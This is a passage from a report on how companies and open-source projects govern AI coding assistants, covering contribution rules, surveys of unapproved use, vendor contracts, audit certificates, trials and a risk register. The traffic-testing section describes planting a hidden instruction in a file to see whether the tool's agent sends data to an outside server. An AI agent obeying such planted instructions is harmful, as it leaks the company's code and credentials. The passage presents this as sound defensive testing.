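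That last piece of advice is useful because a developer may have a personal and a business plan in the same editor and not notice which is active. But the exception for personal plans, which requires written approval and that training be turned off, is hard to enforce. The university can record its approvals, but it cannot see the training setting, which the user could switch back on later.

### Open-source projects

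Open-source projects publish their code, so they have no reason to worry that an AI vendor will see it. Their rules cover the code that contributors submit, because a project that accepts a copied function may distribute it to thousands of companies before anyone notices.

Gentoo, a volunteer-maintained version of the Linux operating system, adopted one of the strictest rules in April 2024. Its council made it "expressly forbidden" to contribute content created with the help of AI language tools, citing concerns about copyright, quality and ethics. The rule covers only contributions to Gentoo itself, so Gentoo can still distribute other people's programs that contain AI-written code.

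QEMU, a program that imitates one kind of computer on another, adopted a similar ban in June 2025 for a more specific legal reason. Its contributors sign the Developer Certificate of Origin, which states that they have the right to submit their code under the project's licence. QEMU's maintainers doubted that anyone could honestly sign this for AI output while its copyright and licensing status was unsettled. Contributors could still use AI to research a programming interface or find a bug, as long as their contribution included none of its output.

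The Linux kernel uses the same certificate but accepts AI-assisted code. According to its documentation, only a human can sign the certificate, and that person must review all the AI-written code, make sure it complies with the kernel's licence and take full responsibility for it. The contribution should also carry an "Assisted-by" label that names the tool and model.

These projects disagree mainly about how much a person can truthfully certify. Someone who reviews a suggestion can tell whether it works, but usually not whether the model copied it from another project. The kernel's rule makes clear who is responsible if it did, while QEMU's is meant to keep such code out. QEMU's approach is safer in theory, but both projects have to trust their contributors, since AI-written code often looks like code written by people. A ban may also mostly deter honest people, who would otherwise have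 labelled their work.

Companies also have to consider these rules, because many pay employees to work on open-source projects. An engineer whose employer expects heavy use of a coding agent may have to write a fix for QEMU without it, and label agent-assisted fixes sent to the Linux kernel. If the company's policy covers only its own code, the engineer would have to find out about these requirements independently.

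### Developers' concerns and the clarity of the rules

For a study published in 2024, researchers interviewed 27 software professionals, including engineers, team leads and security testers, and analysed 190 Reddit posts and comments. The participants had many concerns about security and quality, but used AI assistants widely, even for security-critical tasks such as looking for vulnerabilities. They distrusted the suggestions, so they checked them much as they would a colleague's code.

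A sample of this kind can show how people think, but not how many developers behave this way. The interviews also took place before agents became common. The habit the participants described is sensible for code the tool suggests, but it doesn't keep the company's own code private, so a rule that only requires employees to "review all AI output" would not address that risk.

Clear rules may also help developers get more from the tools. In 2025, Google's DORA programme surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals and included a question on whether they knew which AI tools their organisation permitted. AI use was associated with greater benefits for individual effectiveness and organisational performance where the organisation's position was clear. This is a correlation, and well-run companies may be better at both writing rules and adopting tools. DORA also measured how clear the policies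 were, not what they contained, so its results don't show whether a strict policy works better than a lenient one.

### How common is unapproved use?

Almost half of the employees surveyed for a 2025 report admitted to using AI in ways that broke company policies, including putting sensitive company information into free public tools. The University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the report. KPMG sells advice on managing AI, but university researchers led the study. People may under-report their own rule-breaking or not know what the rules are.

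Microsoft and LinkedIn reported a higher figure in 2024, when they surveyed 31,000 people in 31 countries and found that 78% of those who used AI at work brought their own tools. Some of these people may not have broken any rule, because their employer allowed this or had no policy, though the figure is often cited as evidence of rule-breaking. Microsoft also sells employers an approved alternative, so it benefits if the figure alarms them.

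Neither survey was limited to programmers. In 2024, the security company Checkmarx asked 900 security managers and specialists about developers' use of AI tools for writing code. About 15% said their organisation banned the tools, yet 99% said its developers used them. If both figures are right, at least some developers ignored the ban at nearly all the organisations that had one. However, a single developer using the tools would be enough for a respondent to report use, and the respondents were describing other people's behaviour. Checkmarx sells tools that scan code for flaws, so it too benefits from concern about AI-written code.

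Measurements from computers and networks do not depend on employees reporting their own behaviour honestly, though security vendors collect most of them. Cyberhaven, which sells software that tracks and blocks the movement of company data, analysed the activity of three million workers in 2024. About half of the source code they put into AI tools went to accounts that their company did not manage. This is the most relevant figure for a company worried about its code, but it is more than two years old, and far fewer employers had bought business plans then.

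Netskope, a network security company, published a newer measurement in January 2026, based on its customers' internet traffic. The percentages are shares of the people who used generative AI at work.

| Accounts used at work | A year earlier | Latest measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Any personal account | 78% | 47% |
| Any company-managed account | 25% | 62% |
| Both | 4% | 9% |

The large drop in personal accounts is more persuasive than an alarming number would be, because Netskope's business depends on companies worrying about such accounts. But the figures cover all generative AI, not only coding tools, and they don't show how many of the personal accounts were used against company rules. Netskope's customers also pay for monitoring, so they probably control staff use more tightly than other firms do. Neither company's figures include what employees do on their own phones and home computers.

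### Do bans push employees onto personal accounts?

The British, French and German authorities all expect employees without an approved tool to use an unapproved one. This is plausible, and Netskope's figures support it, since personal use fell while company accounts spread. The figures don't prove it, because employers may also have blocked more personal accounts that year, which would produce the same pattern.

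In 2024, the software company Software AG surveyed 6,000 office workers in the United States, Britain and Germany. Half used AI tools that their employer had not provided, and 46% said they would refuse to give such tools up even after a complete ban. They may act differently when their jobs are at stake. To find out whether bans increase personal use or just fail to eliminate it, researchers would need to follow similar companies before and after some of them introduced a ban, and measure how much code went to personal accounts in each.

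Even an imperfect ban can reduce the total amount of code that leaves a company. If a ban made 80 of 100 developers stop using an approved tool and the other 20 switch to personal plans, fewer developers would send code out. But the code from those 20 would go to vendors with weaker duties to protect it, and the company would know less about what was sent. For routine business software, where a good contract already deals with most of the risk, the ban would probably leave the company worse off. For code whose exposure the company could not tolerate under any contract, it would need to make personal accounts hard to reach as well as ban the tools.

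A ban is easier to enforce in highly sensitive work. A defence contractor may keep its code on computers with no internet connection, so an engineer who wanted to use a personal plan would have to copy the code out deliberately. Few people will do that to save an hour. A ban can also be legally necessary for export-controlled data or for client code under a strict confidentiality agreement. In these cases, a self-hosted model can reduce the temptation to break the ban.

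A narrow ban also gives employees less reason to look for a way round it. Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted only one model, and Nvidia had its own models for work it considered sensitive. Goldman's traders, by contrast, have no internal replacement for the coding tools they lost, Cornelißen reports. They have an obvious reason to try their personal accounts, but a large bank can block those services on its own machines and already monitors much of what its staff send. A smaller firm that copied Goldman's rule without that monitoring could be much less confident that its employees would follow it.

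## How do legal and security teams assess a tool before deployment?

Legal and security teams work out which code a tool would send, to which companies and on what terms. They then have to test whether the tool behaves that way, because the contract and the vendor's certificates give only part of the answer. Organisations that have published their trials measured in some detail how much time developers saved, but hardly measured the risk of exposing code.

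### The steps of a review

Companies arrange these steps differently, and a small firm may give several of them to one person. It makes sense to start with the steps that take the least work, because they can make the more laborious ones unnecessary.

| Step | Who leads it | Document | What would stop the deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the use | Engineering manager | List of features, users and plan | Nobody can name the features developers need |
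| 2. Classify repositories | Code owners, with a lawyer | Inventory with a class for each repository | A client contract or export rule forbids sending the code |
| 3. Map the data flow | Security architect | Diagram of what goes to which company | The vendor won't name a company that receives code |
| 4. Read the contract | Lawyer and privacy officer | Vendor's answers, requested changes, DPIA if needed | The vendor may train on the code |
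| 5. Check security evidence | Security team | Notes on scope and gaps | The audit reports leave out the coding tool |
| 6. Test the tool | Security engineers | Test log | The tool sends files it should not |
| 7. Run a limited trial | Engineering manager and security team | Trial report | Code or data gets out |
| 8. Decide | Executive responsible for the risk | Signed decision with conditions | The remaining risk exceeds the company's limit |
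| 9. Plan the next review | Person named in the decision | Date and list of triggers | Nobody accepts responsibility for the tool |

A problem at one step doesn't have to end the project. If one client's contract forbids outside processing, for instance, the company can leave out that client's code and use the tool on the rest.

The British government's *AI Insights* recommends involving commercial staff from the start, because they know the organisation's rules on security approval and data protection impact assessments. They also have more bargaining power before developers depend on the tool.

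### Defining the use and sorting the code

Suppose a payments company with 500 developers wants a cloud coding tool. The engineering manager first asks for "an AI assistant", which is too vague to assess because inline completion sends far less data than an agent does. The revised request covers inline completion, chat and an agent in the editor, all on a business plan. It excludes connections to outside services and agents that run on the vendor's computers.

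The company then sorts its 1,000 repositories into three classes.

| Class | Repositories | Examples | Proposed use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 800 | Website, internal tools | All the requested features |
| Confidential | 180 | Payment routing, code written for merchants | Only models with zero data retention (ZDR), and client consent where needed |
| Restricted | 20 | Fraud rules, encryption | Self-hosted model only |

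Singapore's Government Technology Agency recommends a similar division. *Harnessing the Potential of Gen-AI Coding Assistants in Public Sector Software Development* (Ng, Fauzi and colleagues, 2024) advises agencies to use cloud tools for code classed as "Open" and to consider self-hosted tools for confidential code. It also suggests that agencies check whether they could reclassify code so that they can use cloud tools. This is reasonable if the old label was too strict, but it gives teams a reason to label code too leniently to get the better tool. The payments company could let each team propose a class and have someone outside the team approve it.

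To draw the data-flow diagram, the security architect traces one request from each feature through the company's gateway, the vendor, the model provider and the cloud host. At each stop, the architect notes what data arrives, which country it is in, how long it stays and who can read it. Telemetry, safety logs and support requests need their own lines on the diagram because they often go elsewhere.

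This exercise can also reveal that a team keeps live credentials where it writes code, which *AI Insights* advises against. A contract would not fix this, so the team would have to move the credentials before continuing.

### The contract questions that matter most

| Question | Acceptable answer | Unacceptable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who may train models on our prompts, outputs or metadata? | Nobody, including affiliates, without our separate written consent | "We may use data to improve our services" |
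| How long do you keep our data? | A fixed period for each feature and model, with listed exceptions | "As long as necessary" |
| Who can read it? | Named roles, with logged access and a duty of confidentiality that lasts as long as any copy | Any employee with a business need |
| Which other companies receive it? | A list for each feature, with notice of changes and a way to refuse them | A list that can change without notice |
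| Do new models and preview features follow the same terms? | Yes, or they stay off until our administrator enables them | They have separate terms and are on by default |
| When will you tell us about a breach? | Within a fixed number of hours, including breaches at your suppliers | Once your own investigation is complete |
| May we test the tool and check your compliance? | Yes, including inspecting traffic from our own machines | No, but you will complete our questionnaire |
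| What happens when the contract ends? | You delete prompts, logs, indexes and any model trained for us, and confirm it in writing | You close the account |
| Who pays if a suggestion infringes copyright? | You do, for suggested code, under conditions we can meet | The promise covers only the software itself |
| Can you change these terms? | Not during the contract without our agreement | Yes, by updating a web page |

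A company should not use a tool on code it wants to keep secret if the vendor trains models on customers' code or accepts no duty of confidentiality. The company can compensate for some other weaknesses in the vendor's terms. For example, if the vendor will not promise notice of new model providers, an administrator may be able to lock the list of available models.

The lawyer also has to check that each answer is part of the contract. A salesperson's emailed assurance may have no legal force if a clause makes the contract the entire agreement. Many contracts include the vendor's web pages by reference, and the vendor may be free to edit those pages later. The lawyer can attach dated copies and add a clause that gives the copies priority.

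A small customer often has to accept the vendor's standard terms, so its main choice is which code and features to allow. This is another reason to classify the repositories first.

### What the certificates establish

Vendors usually answer security questions by sending audit reports and certificates.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | An auditor tested the vendor's controls over a stated period and recorded the failures it found | Whether the controls cover the newest features and the model provider |
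| ISO 27001 | The vendor has a system for managing information security within a stated scope | Whether a particular control worked on a particular day |
| ISO 42001 | The vendor has a system for managing the risks of its AI, such as assessing its effects on people | Whether the model memorises code or obeys planted instructions |

SOC 2 is a framework from the AICPA, the American accountants' institute. Umesh (2026) explains in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that an examination considers controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A vendor can choose to cover security alone, so the customer has to check that the report includes confidentiality. A Type I report assesses the design of the controls on one date, whereas a Type II report also tests whether they worked over several months.

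A Type II report is the most useful of the three because it describes the auditor's tests. The details worth checking are the product's name, the end date of the audit period, any exceptions, and what the customer must do for the controls to work. The report may also exclude suppliers, including the model provider, which runs the model on the prompt.

ISO certificates are much shorter. The customer needs the scope statement, because a certificate covering only the vendor's head office and billing system would be little help to a company buying its coding agent. For ISO 27001, the customer can also ask for the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the vendor has adopted.

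None of these documents stops a vendor from training on customers' code, since a vendor could manage that training data securely and pass every audit.

The SOC 2 criteria may soon fit AI tools better. In October 2026 the AICPA proposed new points for auditors to consider, including prompt manipulation, model monitoring and the management of training data. Comments close on 15 January 2027, and the new criteria would apply to examinations starting on or after 31 December 2027, though vendors could adopt them sooner. The AICPA is also consulting on how vendors describe their systems in SOC 2 reports (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). Until the new criteria apply, customers shouldn't assume that a clean report covers prompt injection.

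A separate certification for AI systems and agents appeared in October 2026. The AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from such systems (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). A buyer would still need to ask which product and version the reviewers examined.

The reliability of an audit depends on the auditor. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from the cybersecurity research firm IANS, reports that an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a startup that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 and sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. The allegations are unproven, but IANS warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates might be liable themselves.

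Preparing for an audit and carrying it out should be separate jobs. When LiteLLM, which makes a gateway for AI models, decided to renew two certifications, its chief executive announced that the compliance company Vanta would help and that LiteLLM was also looking for independent auditors (Dholakia, in *LiteLLM + Vanta*). A customer can take a few minutes to check who signed a report and contact that firm directly.

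### Checking promises against behaviour

A common objection to this kind of review is that questionnaires record what a vendor promises rather than what its tool does. The person who fills one in may work in sales or compliance and not know what a new feature uploads. A review based on ZCode's privacy policy, for instance, would have missed its background uploads.

Traffic tests address part of this problem. Security engineers build a small project of invented code, with a different distinctive phrase in each file and a few fake credentials that raise an alarm if anyone tries to use them. They install the tool on a clean machine, route its traffic through a decrypting proxy, and use each feature in turn. Then they search the recorded traffic for the phrases.

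Engineers can put a unique phrase in each of several test files and check which phrases the tool uploads. If inline completion uploads a phrase from an unopened file, the tool reads more than the engineers expected. If it uploads one from an excluded file, the exclusion has failed. They can also leave the tool idle overnight and check for large uploads, which would need an explanation. To test whether the tool's agent follows hidden instructions, they can hide one in a file telling it to send a phrase to a server they control.

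These tests cover only one version of the tool over a few days, and a vendor can change its servers without updating the program on the developer's machine. If the tool encrypts data separately, the engineers can see only the data's size and destination. The tests also don't show what happens to the code after it reaches the vendor. Some vendors' terms restrict security testing, so the company should get permission in the contract before it starts.

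Audit rights let a customer check some of what happens at the vendor. The customer might ask to see records of staff access to its prompts. It might also send a distinctive test prompt, wait until the storage period ends, and ask the vendor to search for it, though this relies on the vendor to search honestly and everywhere. Large banks may get the right to send their own auditors, while a firm with 20 licences will probably get a copy of the SOC 2 report.

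Repeated reviews can catch later changes. Together, these measures make it harder for a vendor to break a promise unnoticed, but they can't prove that the vendor has never trained on a customer's code. A company may reasonably decide that no vendor's promise is enough for its most valuable code.

### What published trials measured

| Organisation | What happened before the trial | Trial | What it measured about risk |
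|---|---|---|---|
| ANZ Bank | Legal and security teams helped assess intellectual property, data security and privacy | Over 100 engineers, six weeks in 2023 | Security flaws in submitted code, with no conclusion |
| Zoominfo | Participants took security training and accepted company policies in writing | 126 engineers, two weeks in 2023 | Participants' ratings of their own security awareness |
| British government | Officials compared tools for maturity and suitability | About 1,900 assigned licences, three months from November 2024 | No published measure of security or data exposure |

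ANZ's preparation is the best documented of the three. *The Impact of AI Tool on Engineering at ANZ Bank* (Chatterjee, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the bank's legal and security teams first helped to assess the risks and develop guidelines. Participants also had to read and accept a playbook. The paper doesn't set out the guidelines or any uses the reviewers rejected, so other companies can copy the procedure but would have to decide for themselves which uses to allow.

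After two weeks of preparation, the engineers tried Copilot on everyday tasks for two weeks. The researchers then split them into two groups and gave everyone the same six Python problems, but only one group could use Copilot. The next week the groups swapped and solved six more. Engineers reported taking about 42% less time with Copilot.

Chatterjee and colleagues tested security with one problem each week. The first was to write a function that stores passwords safely, and the second was to write a small service that runs commands without letting an attacker insert others. They scanned the answers with SonarQube, a program that looks for flaws in code. Only one result was above zero, which was too little to compare the groups. They explain that the programs were too short to leave much room for flaws.

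The ANZ Bank study recommended deploying Copilot, subject to further security analysis. ANZ began the rollout in October 2023 and later reported that 3,200 engineers were using the tool. The study is now out of date as a test of Copilot, which had no coding agent at the time. Even then, scanning finished programs could not have shown whether prompts had carried the bank's own code or credentials outside the company.

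Five engineers at the business data company Zoominfo tried Copilot for a week before the main trial, according to *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* (Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues, 2025). To join the main trial, engineers had to complete training in security code review and acknowledge the company's policies on generative AI, data governance and data classification. Zoominfo ran its own GitHub server for most of its repositories, so Copilot probably sent GitHub code that GitHub did not already hold.

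After two weeks, 72 participants answered a survey. On average, they rated both their awareness of sensitive information exposure and their confidence in assessing vulnerabilities at 8.2 out of 10. These self-ratings don't measure how many credentials the tool sent, and an engineer who failed to notice an exposure could still give a high score. Zoominfo found no outstanding issues in the survey and began the rollout nine days after the trial ended. Bakal and colleagues list data exposure and copied code as possible problems they had not observed, but describe no measurement that would have detected them.

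The British trial was much larger. Government Digital Service's *AI coding assistant trial* (2025) reports that officials chose GitHub Copilot and Gemini Code Assist as the most mature tools, and that more than 50 public organisations received licences. Participants also got training and guidance, according to DSIT's *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year*. The main analysis used 424 survey responses. Users estimated that they saved 56 minutes per working day, though the Government Digital Service acknowledges that optimism may have inflated this estimate. The service also collected data on active users, chats and accepted lines, but one month of it was missing.

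In Singapore's pilot with 70 developers, which included security, many saw no significant improvement in the code. This result again concerns the quality of the output. Studies in this field often focus on productivity, and *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) lists several other company studies that set out to measure time or productivity.

The payments company could measure exposure directly by using its gateway to count blocked credentials per thousand prompts, attempts to open excluded files and connections to unexpected addresses. These events happen often enough for a trial to detect.

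Serious leaks are rarer, and a short trial gives little information about how often they happen. Suppose 50 developers use the tool for six weeks, or 300 developer-weeks, without a leak. By a standard rule of thumb, an event that has not happened in *n* independent trials could still have a true rate as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). Here that is 3/300, or 1% per developer-week. All 500 developers would work 26,000 developer-weeks in a year, so the result would be compatible with up to 260 leaks a year, though the true number is probably far lower.

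### A risk register for the payments company

Many organisations rate risks in words rather than numbers. The British Ministry of Justice's draft *AI Coding Assistant Strategy* (June 2026) assigns a medium likelihood and a high impact to the risk that approved tools expose code or data through training or logging. It rates the continued use of unapproved tools as high on both. Managers can use such ratings to decide what to discuss first, but not to judge whether a safeguard is worth $250,000 a year.

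The company can estimate its expected annual loss by multiplying the probability of an event in a year by the loss it would cause. The figures below are invented. The brackets contain the company's best guesses, and "before" means developers use the business plan with its default settings on every repository.

| Risk | Likelihood in a year | Loss | Expected loss before controls | Expected loss after controls |
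|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder uses a leaked credential | 2–20% (10%) | $0.5–5m ($2m) | $200,000 | $60,000 |
| A breach at the vendor exposes code | 1–10% (4%) | $0.5–10m ($3m) | $120,000 | $40,000 |
| Fraud rules reach criminals or a competitor | 0.1–2% (0.5%) | $5–50m ($20m) | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| An agent publishes customer data | 1–15% (5%) | $0.2–4m ($1m) | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Copied code leads to a legal claim | 0.5–5% (2%) | $0.1–2m ($0.5m) | $10,000 | $5,000 |
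| Total | | | $480,000 | $135,000 |

Scanning prompts and moving credentials out of the project cut the likelihood of the first event from 10% to 3%. Zero data retention and the exclusion of restricted code reduce the likely loss from a breach at the vendor from $3 million to $1 million, though they don't prevent the breach. A self-hosted model for the restricted repositories cuts the risk to the fraud rules from 0.5% to 0.1%. Barring agents from creating public repositories cuts the likelihood of the fourth event to 1%, and a public-code filter halves the likelihood of the fifth.

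Together, the controls save $345,000 a year. If they cost $250,000, mostly for the gateway and the people who run it, the company comes out $95,000 ahead and should buy them.

But this result depends heavily on the first row. If the likelihood of a damaging credential leak is 2% instead of 10%, and the controls still prevent 70% of such leaks, the saving in that row falls from $140,000 to $28,000. The total saving is then $233,000, so the controls cost $17,000 more than they save. They break even at a likelihood of about 3.2%, and the company cannot determine from published incident counts or a six-week trial whether its own likelihood is above or below that figure.

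The total for the whole register is just as uncertain. The expected loss before controls is $22,500 with every input at the low end and $3.7 million with every input at the high end, so a single total of $480,000 looks much more precise than it is.

The register is still useful because some controls make sense under almost any estimate. Barring agents from creating public repositories might take an engineer a day, or about $1,000. Even at the lowest likelihood and loss in that row, it saves $1,600 a year. The company can adopt such controls immediately and focus on improving its estimates for the gateway.

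Expected loss is also the same for a 0.5% chance of losing $20 million and a certain loss of $100,000. The company might easily survive losing $100,000 but not $20 million, so its directors could sensibly pay more to protect the fraud rules than the calculation would justify.

The decision to deploy the tool at all depends less on these numbers. If licences cost $240,000 a year, the total with the controls and the remaining expected loss is $625,000. At $80 per hour of developer time, the tool pays for itself once it saves each of the 500 developers about 16 hours a year. The British participants would have saved that much in less than four weeks by their own estimates, and within a year even if they had overestimated their savings tenfold. This strongly supports allowing the tool on ordinary code, but it gives little reason to send out the fraud rules, since only the few developers who work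 on them would save time.

The executive could therefore approve the tool for ordinary repositories, allow it on confidential ones once the lawyers have checked the clients' contracts, and keep restricted code on the self-hosted model. The signed decision should record the estimates so that the next reviewer can see which were wrong.

### When to review the tool again

A yearly review is a reasonable minimum, but coding tools change faster than that. IDM's *DTA Reveals Early Insights from Government Copilot Trial* reports that Australia's Digital Transformation Agency questioned how well a one-time security assessment works for products that keep changing. The trial covered Microsoft's office assistant, not a coding tool, but the problem is at least as serious for a coding agent that gains new abilities every few weeks.

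The company therefore also needs a list of events that trigger a new review before the date arrives.

| Event | Who should notice | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A feature reads more files or runs more commands | Administrator | Data-flow map and traffic test |
| A new model or hosting company appears | Administrator | Data-flow map, storage terms and transfers abroad |
| The vendor changes its terms or its owner | Lawyer | Contract questions |
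| The vendor or a supplier reports a breach | Security team | Security evidence, after replacing exposed credentials |
| An audit report expires or lists a serious failure | Security team | Security evidence |
| A team wants to use the tool on a more sensitive class of code | Code owner | The whole review for that class |

Most of these events happened to users of well-known tools in 2026 alone. Anthropic's June storage rule applied to new models, and Cursor changed its indexing, suffered a breach and got a new owner. *AI Insights* advises teams to check each version's changelog for changes to licences or privileges. An administrator can also delay each update for a few days and rerun the traffic test automatically, though this won't catch changes on the vendor's servers.

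Assessing a tool takes staff time, and an organisation may make tools available before the checks are finished. The Ministry of Justice's draft provides for regular reviews and a defined process for assessing new tools, and it bans training on the ministry's code without explicit approval. It lists five tools that teams can already choose from, including Copilot, Codex and Claude Code. In June 2026, however, the ministry had not confirmed the required security settings for any of its approved tools and did not know how many data exposures had occurred. It aimed to confirm the settings for all of them by March 2027.
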